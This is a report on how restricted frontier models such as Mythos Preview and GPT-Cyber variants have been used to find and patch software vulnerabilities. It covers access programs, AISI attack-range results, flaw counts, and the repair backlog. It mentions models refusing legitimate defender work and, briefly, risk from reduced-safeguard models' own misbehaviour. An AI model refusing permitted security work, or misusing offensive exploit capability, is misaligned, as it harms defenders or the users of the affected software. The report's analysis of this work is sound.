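
The two designs were furthest apart in April.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 50 organizations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| What they get | Mythos Preview, which the public can't use | Public models with fewer refusals, and GPT-5.4-Cyber for the top tiers |
| How they get in | Selection by Anthropic | Identity checks, with more vetting for higher tiers |
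| Financial support | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | $10 million in credits |
| Main objection | It leaves most defenders out | It makes misuse likelier |

Anthropic argues that a few dozen well-chosen organizations can protect much of the world because each fix has a wide reach. Keeping the list short also makes it easier to monitor how members use the model and to require them to secure their accounts.

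Still, most software doesn't belong to those organizations. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members would have been one in a thousand. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's newest model, arguing that companies with large security budgets get a head start while the independent maintainers whose code they depend on have to deal with whatever the automated search turns up.

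Choosing a small group of participants also gives an AI company power over the security market. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that competitive advantage in security, which used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. Security companies outside the program have to compete with rivals inside it. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run this kind of work, which would partly address this concern.

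OpenAI opposed limiting access to a short list of defenders on principle, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria and increasingly automatic checks, so that a small hospital's security team could qualify on the same terms as a bank's. The company also expected other capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. If that is right, attackers will have other ways to get help, so turning away legitimate defenders does more harm than it first appears to.

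But an identity check can't reveal what someone intends, and thieves can take over an honest person's account. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of misusing it or losing it to a thief. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 18% among 200 people and over 99% among 5,000. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, from misuse or from the models' own misbehaviour, but judged the benefit to defenders worth that risk.

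The comparison makes Glasswing look somewhat smaller than it is, because its membership figures count organizations rather than people. The tier its members are in currently allows up to 25 approved users per organization, so 200 organizations could have 5,000 people using the model. The risk per person is probably lower, though, because these users would be employees on company-controlled devices.

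On OpenAI's advanced requests, Daybreak Blue was almost as restrictive as ordinary access, so someone who hijacked a Blue account would gain little help with the most attack-like work. That is a good argument for giving many defenders the lower tier and few the upper one. But the React example is a reason for caution, because the lower tier wrote a working exploit for a published flaw and refused only to run it against a live site. An attacker could copy the exploit and run it against any website that hadn't yet installed the fix.

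Both companies have moved towards this layered design. Anthropic's lowest tier now includes Mythos, which it once reserved for the short list, and OpenAI has made its top tier stricter. In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. An independent researcher who wants a company's latest model with relaxed safeguards now has a better chance at Anthropic, which began with the narrower program.

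### Refusals, delays and cost

Defenders complain most often about refusals. Many were meeting high refusal rates across all the frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Verification helps, and approval is sometimes quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the verification program that afternoon.

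Approved users can still encounter refusals, however. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less partly because researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber had complained of persistent refusals, and Anthropic warns approved members that its filters may still block permitted work. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He credited better reasoning, and added that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI published his comment in its announcement, so the comment is probably among the most favourable the company received.

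Getting access can also be slow. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is making reviews take longer. Members can also lose access for reasons other than misuse. If an organization using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of approved users in the upper tiers, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI told existing individual members they would lose access unless they adopted a physical security key and met its other account rules by October 1. These rules protect the head start by making accounts harder to steal, but they are hardest to follow for people without an IT department.

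Defenders also differ in how much scanning they can afford. *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's list price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Mythos Preview's list price was two and a half times that. Subscribers to Anthropic's basic paid plan can use Mythos only by buying extra usage. A member with $2 million in credits can scan the same code repeatedly, while a volunteer paying out of pocket might stop after one pass and miss flaws that turn up only on later runs.

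### A different head start for each defender

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If the head start ends then, its length depends heavily on when a defender got access, because access widened in stages.

| Defender | Access from | Head start if it ends in early December 2026 | Head start if it ends in early June 2027 |
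|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | April 7 or earlier | 8 months | 14 months |
| Organizations added in June | June 2 or later | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enterprise customers, scans only | August 21 | 3½ months | 9½ months |
| Verified individuals | October 6 | 2 months | 8 months |

The dates are rough. Attackers might get a matching model sooner by stealing one, or later if the other companies guard their models well. Even so, the first members had about six months more early access than an independent maintainer who joined in October.

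Two things partly offset the maintainer's six-month delay. Members' fixes to shared software also protect nonmembers, and Glasswing members could search open-source projects as well as their own code. Someone who joined in October also started with Mythos 5.1, a later model than the launch partners had in April. The delay does the most harm in code that only one organization uses or that no member thought important enough to search.

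OpenAI's tiers create a similar delay with each new model. Approved Red organizations can already use GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals, but individuals with Blue access have to wait for OpenAI to give them the same access or use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol.

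## What have defenders found with early access?

On May 22, 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic announced that it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. It is much less certain how many of these flaws attackers would have used, or how many a public model would also have found.

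### How a model searches code

The model reads a piece of code, guesses how it might fail, then writes a test that should trigger the failure and runs it on an isolated machine. If the program fails as predicted, that is good evidence of a real flaw, and the model writes a report. Otherwise it revises the guess or moves on.

The ability to run tests made a big difference at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 read the code without running tests and raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

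Engineers surround the model with software, called a harness, that runs this loop many times and sorts the results. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites, explains in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that a single session isn't enough. On a program of 100,000 lines, a session usefully covers perhaps a thousandth of the code before the model runs out of room for what it has read. Cloudflare's harness therefore starts with an agent that maps the program, then runs about fifty others at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one place.

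Cloudflare also learned that a model told to find bugs will report some even in sound code. In its harness, a separate agent tries to disprove each finding but cannot add new ones. Other agents merge duplicates and check whether an outsider could reach the flaw, since a flaw that no attacker can reach does little harm.

### What the partners found

Mozilla has published the most detailed results. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some were old, including one that had been in the code for 20 years.

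Mozilla gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory error that ordinary browsing can trigger, usually without building an exploit to confirm that an attacker could use them. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage, so an attacker generally can't break in with one high-rated bug and has to combine several flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as having seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but no human team could have found so many so quickly.

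The AI's failed attempts also tested an existing defense. Security researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with some shared objects that the browser's most privileged code relies on. Mozilla had responded by locking all of these objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its logs showed that the AI tried this route many times without success.

Cloudflare searched more than fifty of its code repositories and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. That claim covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the result can't be attributed to either company's models alone. Amazon Web Services said Mythos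 Preview was better than earlier models and had helped it find "additional opportunities" to strengthen some of its best-tested code. Epoch AI points out that none of these partners is neutral, because Anthropic gave them free credits.

Anthropic published a far larger count in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 through October. More than 33,000 of the total had so far been rated critical or high. Anthropic based these figures on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

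Outsiders can't check most of what defenders have found, because only the open-source findings are open to inspection. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's public records.

### What outside reviewers confirmed

Some of the open-source findings are easy to verify. Anthropic highlighted its discovery of a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a computer running the OpenBSD operating system by sending it a little data. The programmer Simon Willison looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public code history and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

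Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce the rest of the flaws and judge their severity. By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be real and high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

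One of the serious flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

The totals so far look like this:

| Search | Flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 (66%) |
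| Cloudflare, by late May | 2,000 | 400 (20%) |
| Open-source flaws that reviewers examined by late May | 1,587 real, out of 1,752 | 1,094 (62% of 1,752) |
| Surveyed Glasswing partners (April to July) and open-source scans (to October) | about 134,500 | over 33,000 (25%) |

The percentages are hard to compare. The reviewers saw only flaws that the model had already rated as serious, which raises their percentage. The last row probably understates the serious share, since some flaws in that row may not have a rating yet.

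By November 2 the open-source list had grown to 37,966 candidates. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so the rate for the rest could be higher or lower. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone else had already reported, and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach them. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

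Maintainers have been harder to convince than the security firms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen traces that count to a LinkedIn post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and cites a broader analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the argument, but a gap that wide is good reason to be suspicious of any count based on the model's own ratings.

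### How good was the model at attacking?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what Mythos Preview could do for an attacker. In its capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The institute also ran the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

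Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had got stuck.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. Mythos Preview started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably get further.

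OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use with safeguards, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. This was one reason sceptics doubted that Mythos was exceptional.

### Did defenders need a restricted model?

Early access helps defenders most if the restricted model finds flaws that public models miss. If public models find the same flaws, both defenders and attackers could have started looking for them without Anthropic's permission.

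Epoch AI's June review attributes part of the disagreement to confusion over versions of Mythos Preview. Some sceptics compared GPT-5.5 with an early version that was about equally good, whereas Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. Models also scored so close to the maximum on many of the tests that the results could hardly show a difference. On newer, harder tests of exploit-writing, the stronger version was clearly ahead.

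Discovery is harder to judge. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 well-known organizations published. Compared with the 2025 level, the count was up 142% in April and 262% the next month. But spending on finding vulnerabilities rose at the same time, which could explain much of the increase.

Mozilla's figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Its earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, while its later search with Mythos Preview found 271, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own harness and learned to run many searches in parallel. In April, it used the same harness to find about 308 bugs with Mythos Preview and roughly 37 with other models, but it doesn't say how much searching each model did.

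Cloudflare made a fairer comparison by running other leading models in the same harness. They found quite a few of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, which showed Cloudflare which minor bugs it needed to fix. Cloudflare doesn't say how many of Mythos Preview's bugs the other models found.

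An internal Anthropic test, cited by Epoch AI, measures how well models find and exploit flaws in open-source programs, with a crash as the minimum success. Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the public model Claude Opus 4.8, so the public model could already do most of what Mythos did on this measure.

Mythos Preview added very little on curl, which several AI tools had already searched. It reported five flaws, but only one held up, and that one was low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more or better flaws than the earlier tools had. However, developers and researchers have audited curl more heavily than almost any other program, so there may have been little left to find.

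Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company Aisle, makes the most detailed case that defenders don't need Mythos. Aisle sells a competing AI system. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code behind two flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could let a stranger take over a server. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one model fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another got part of the way. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself, and that using a cheap model to scan all the code can work better than using a much stronger one to scan only part of it.

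Critics replied that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the models received detailed context, including which code to examine and what kinds of bug to consider. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. The models also made many mistakes on the easier task. When Aisle gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, they reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. A model that does this across a whole operating system would produce more false alarms than its users could handle.

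Fort acknowledged both limits in his article and addressed them with a second experiment, which he describes in *System Over Model*. Aisle built a simple scanner that gives a cheap model one file at a time, then has the model check its own findings over several rounds. Given the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B found the flaw in all three runs and didn't report it in the repaired version. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, found it in two of three runs.

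Aisle then ran GPT-5.4-nano over all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Aisle's staff, with help from AI coding assistants, examined the best 30 to 40 and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort wrote. One was a memory error about 26 years old, though FreeBSD had yet to decide how serious it was. All of Aisle's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees.

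This is a good answer to the haystack objection, but only for some flaws. Aisle had tuned the scanner for memory errors, and Fort concedes that it would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that Aisle's full system had found. Cheap models are also inconsistent. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, reports that when an independent researcher reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, both at first appeared to miss the known flaw. People and stronger models still largely handled the most expensive part of the work, sorting a few real bugs from hundreds of doubtful ones.

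Other results support a weaker version of Fort's claim. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reports reproducing some of the frontier findings and discovering new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Microsoft built a system of more than 100 specialized agents, running on several models, that found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical.

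AI systems were also finding flaws well before Mythos. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) lists several examples from the summer of 2025. The company XBOW submitted over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months, seven teams in a US government contest found 54 in four hours of computing, and Google announced flaws found by its Big Sleep system.

Fort later went further and claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Aisle's full system matches Mythos at finding zero-days. In a forum comment, Fort cited a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, on which Aisle was ahead of Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the number of zero-days with public catalogue entries. But a count of public entries leaves out whatever Glasswing partners fixed quietly, and it doesn't show how much each company spent.

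The evidence suggests that defenders didn't need Mythos to find many of these flaws. Anthropic says that public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos mainly helped by proving that flaws were real and dangerous, which saved defenders time when they had thousands of findings to check.

This partly weakens the case for early access. If a cheap public model can find a flaw, attackers could also have found it in April, so defenders had little or no head start in finding it. Their head start was mostly in writing exploits, which still matters because attackers need exploits as well as flaws.

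### What the counts leave out

Even an accurate count of flaws doesn't show how many of them attackers would have found. Anthropic's records give some indication, because they mark findings that duplicate flaws other people had already reported. VulnCheck had counted 1,654 duplicates by November. These make up 4% of all candidates, but about 23% of the 7,349 findings for which Anthropic had published entries. The 23% is close to the 21.9% that Herr and colleagues measured for Android in 2017.

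The figure is rough. VulnCheck had counted only two duplicates in September, so Anthropic may have labelled most of the duplicates in one batch. The other finders were also people who report flaws, and attackers keep theirs secret. Still, 23% is well above the 5.7% a year that RAND measured, as one would expect if many people were searching the same code with similar tools.

The counts also don't show how many of the flaws matter. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026 up to that point, and knew of attacks on only two. It takes this as a sign that the findings are underwhelming, but a flaw that defenders fix before anyone attacks it also counts as unexploited. The number of attacks would therefore be low whether the program was useless or very successful, and telling which is true would require knowing what attackers would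 have done without the fixes.

The largest unknown is how many flaws remain. Finding 271 bugs in Firefox is a much greater success if it had 300 than if it had 10,000. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in April that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they hadn't yet found them all. The best sign of progress would be a strong new model searching the same code and finding almost nothing. So far curl has come closest, and its developers had long been fixing bugs found by earlier tools when Mythos arrived.

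## Can repair keep up with discovery?

Repair has not kept up so far, at least in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. Companies that fix their own code have done much better. The difference seems to depend more on who has the time and authority to approve a fix than on who can write one.

### From report to release

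curl is a good place to watch a flaw go through repair, because its developers now handle all but high- and critical-severity reports in public. On November 5 they got an automated email from Anthropic's open-source scanner listing 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what they did with the 45.

The first job is to confirm that a flaw is real. AI has made this much easier, because reports now often include a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the failure. Writing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work. The maintainers then have to rank the flaw by what an attacker could gain from it. They judged five of the 45 reports to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described.

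Stenberg writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that this assessment takes hours to days per report, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Some of the 45 reports came with patches that were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Then curl's automated tests run, a maintainer reviews and merges the change, and users wait, perhaps several weeks, for the next release. In October the team brought a release forward because one of its 22 pending fixes was for a high-severity flaw (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

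Within a month of the November email, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. AI had sped up reproducing the problems and some of the drafting, but people still decided what mattered and what went into the program. Their time is the main expense. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything.

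Some of that review can be automated. The security firm Trail of Bits repairs open-source software in a joint project with OpenAI called Patch the Planet. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls removing duplicates the easiest part. Judging severity is harder, since models rate everything critical unless told otherwise. Trail of Bits got the best results when a project had documented which attacks its software should withstand.

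### How much has been fixed?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. The share has risen since then, but so has the backlog. These are the totals that Anthropic published in May and Anthropic updated in November:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
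| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, projects received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that patching rate, the November backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear. Reports that arrived late in the period explain only part of the backlog. By late August, every flaw reported by May 22 had passed the 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them.

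The figures probably overstate the problem. Anthropic misses some patches that projects release without an advisory, and if curl is typical, many of the unfixed findings are ordinary bugs. Anthropic had also reported some flaws to maintainers more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals fell from October's because the company stopped counting duplicates of its own findings and some findings it had withdrawn.

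The patch rate was somewhat higher for serious flaws. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%. According to Anthropic, these flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws patched in the roughly six weeks after the program's launch, so the typical time is likely to be longer. For comparison, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 52 days for software vendors in 2021, from Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days.

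Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November but had sent only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Reporting faster might not help much, since several maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

In the earlier example, a six-month head start removed 34% of the exposure, assuming maintainers fixed 60% of the flaws found. If they fixed only 12%, the head start would remove about 7%. That estimate is too low if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

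Companies working on their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April alone. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes most of this difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for volunteers or going through coordinated disclosure. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were.

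However, the owner of a program can't always fix it, because most modern software contains open-source components that other people maintain. The head of security at Chainguard, a company that supplies secured open-source software, said banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix" (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

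### The load on maintainers

The Linux kernel's security team had to bring in more maintainers to handle its reports, most of which are now correct (Tarreau's account in Willison). Torvalds complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks ago (quoted in Slashdot). The project responded with stricter rules. Bugs found with AI must go directly to the relevant maintainer, not to the private security list, and need a verified reproducer (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). Ideally, they also come with a tested patch (Security Boulevard, *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, 2026).

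OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to about 70. Maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

curl's team has had to deal with both bad reports and good ones. It stopped paying rewards for bug reports early in 2026 because too many were inventions, with functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. Those had practically disappeared by spring. The accurate reports that replaced them take longer to assess, and by May they were arriving more than once a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that the flood kept coming despite longer working hours than ever before.

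In July the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg reported that the maintainers felt immediate relief and got back to improving the program. He doubted that attackers had gained much from the break, though it was too early to know. In late October the team began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help. Stenberg conceded that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Because of the overload, curl's users have already lost some of the secrecy that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide.

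Help has come as money, engineers and tools:

- In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million for open-source security, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced. That is an eighth of the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered Glasswing members the next month, mostly for finding flaws.
- In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, launched Akrites. It provides a shared response team and will maintain critical packages that nobody else looks after.
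- In July, the US government started Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.
- GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, worked with Microsoft to reduce thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

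Patch the Planet gives the best idea of what paid help achieves. One of its engineers spends a week on each project, sorting findings and writing fixes alongside the maintainers. In the first week, the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library for Python, fixed eight reported problems within hours. By early November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. The engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and projects had accepted 472.

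That 23% is about twice the share for Anthropic's reports, although the two counts differ in what they include. Maintainers praised the work, and one said the patches needed only minor changes. Even with paid experts and some of the best models available, two thirds of the issues still had no patch. People working across dozens of unfamiliar projects evidently take longer to write fixes than curl's developers do for their own code.

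### How automated repair works

An automated repair system tries to do most of this work without a person. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. A compiler first translates Ruby code into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out.

The system first reproduces the flaw. It runs the program on an input that makes it crash, while a tool checks for illegal uses of memory. The tool also lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.

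It then has to locate the cause. The crash happens in the virtual machine, which expects any call with 15 or more arguments to have them packed into a list. But the mistake is in the compiler, which sometimes packs them one argument too late. The virtual machine therefore treats an ordinary value as the address of a list and reads memory it shouldn't.

Next, the system proposes a change, rebuilds the program, and reruns the original attack. If the attack fails, the system runs the project's existing tests to check that the change broke nothing.

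In this case, an AI agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the attack, so the patch looked successful, but the compiler was still producing bad instructions. Other parts of the virtual machine could still read the wrong memory, and an input that passed the new check made the program silently use the wrong arguments. The developers' fix corrected the compiler.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested whole systems of this kind in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had inserted into real open-source programs, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. A later study cited by Shen and colleagues examined patches from Claude Code and the winning team, Team Atlanta. Between 16% and 38% of the patches were wrong despite passing every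 automatic check.

Google DeepMind announced a repair agent, CodeMender, two months after the final. It follows similar steps and uses other AI agents to criticize each proposed change. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent a whole class of flaw, which would spare maintainers from handling reports of those flaws one at a time.

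### When a fix passes its tests and is still wrong

Some bad patches leave the flaw in place, as in mruby, while others fix it but break something users need. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a language used for websites. PHP's range function lists the values between two endpoints, and a nonsensical endpoint could crash it. One possible patch rejects every endpoint of an unexpected type. This stops the crash and passes all the old tests, but it also rejects numbers written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a new test, which PHP's developers wrote alongside their own fix, catches the mistake.

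*PatchBench* measures how often this happens. Shen and colleagues gave 11 repair agents, including the top three from DARPA's final, 213 real flaws in C and C++ programs. They altered the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't copy a fix it had seen in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own fixes.

The three best agents passed over 97% of the time when a repair only had to stop the original attack. Their pass rate fell to 75–82% when repairs were tested against several variants of each attack, and to only about half when the repaired program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs. For 67 of the flaws, no agent found a solution, and larger budgets didn't help.

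Half probably understates the success rate for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose real cause lies outside the functions listed at the crash, and agents are weak at fixing these. On the older benchmark, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol changed one of the listed functions in 64% of such cases, though the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere. Still, the drop from 97% is large enough that a team shouldn't install automatic patches just because the original attack has stopped working.

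Le and colleagues report that newer models are better at stopping crashes but only marginally better at passing developers' own tests. Their controlled experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. *PatchBench* is a better guide because it includes much more recent models.

A wrong fix can do more harm than a delay, because users think they are safe and the published change shows attackers where to look. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions, and attackers can do the same.

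### Will better models remove the bottleneck?

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes patching as the new bottleneck. Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, thinks fixing was always the hard part and AI has only made this obvious. Stenberg expects backlogs to grow because the number of reports is rising much faster than the number of maintainers. All three sell something that helps with repair (Stenberg offers paid curl support, which includes security fixes), but the backlog figures support their claims.

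Matt Wilson, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, emphasizes instead that frontier models let defenders fix flaws, as well as find them, faster than was ever possible before. The results from Claude Security's customers and the progress in testing support this view. If a model could write a correct fix and show that it changed nothing else, a maintainer might need only minutes to approve it.

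The disagreement is mostly about how much of a maintainer's judgement a model can replace. Code doesn't always show what a program is supposed to do, as the PHP example shows, or which attacks its developers care about. But developers can write some of this down once and use it in every later search. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, dramatically reduced false alarms. Responsibility is harder to hand over to a model. The Linux kernel project accepts code written with AI but holds the human contributor responsible for it, so every patch still needs a person willing to accept that responsibility.

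The bottleneck could also ease if there is less to fix. Stenberg says new findings in curl tend to be less serious, and he expects reports to slow eventually, though not within the next several months.

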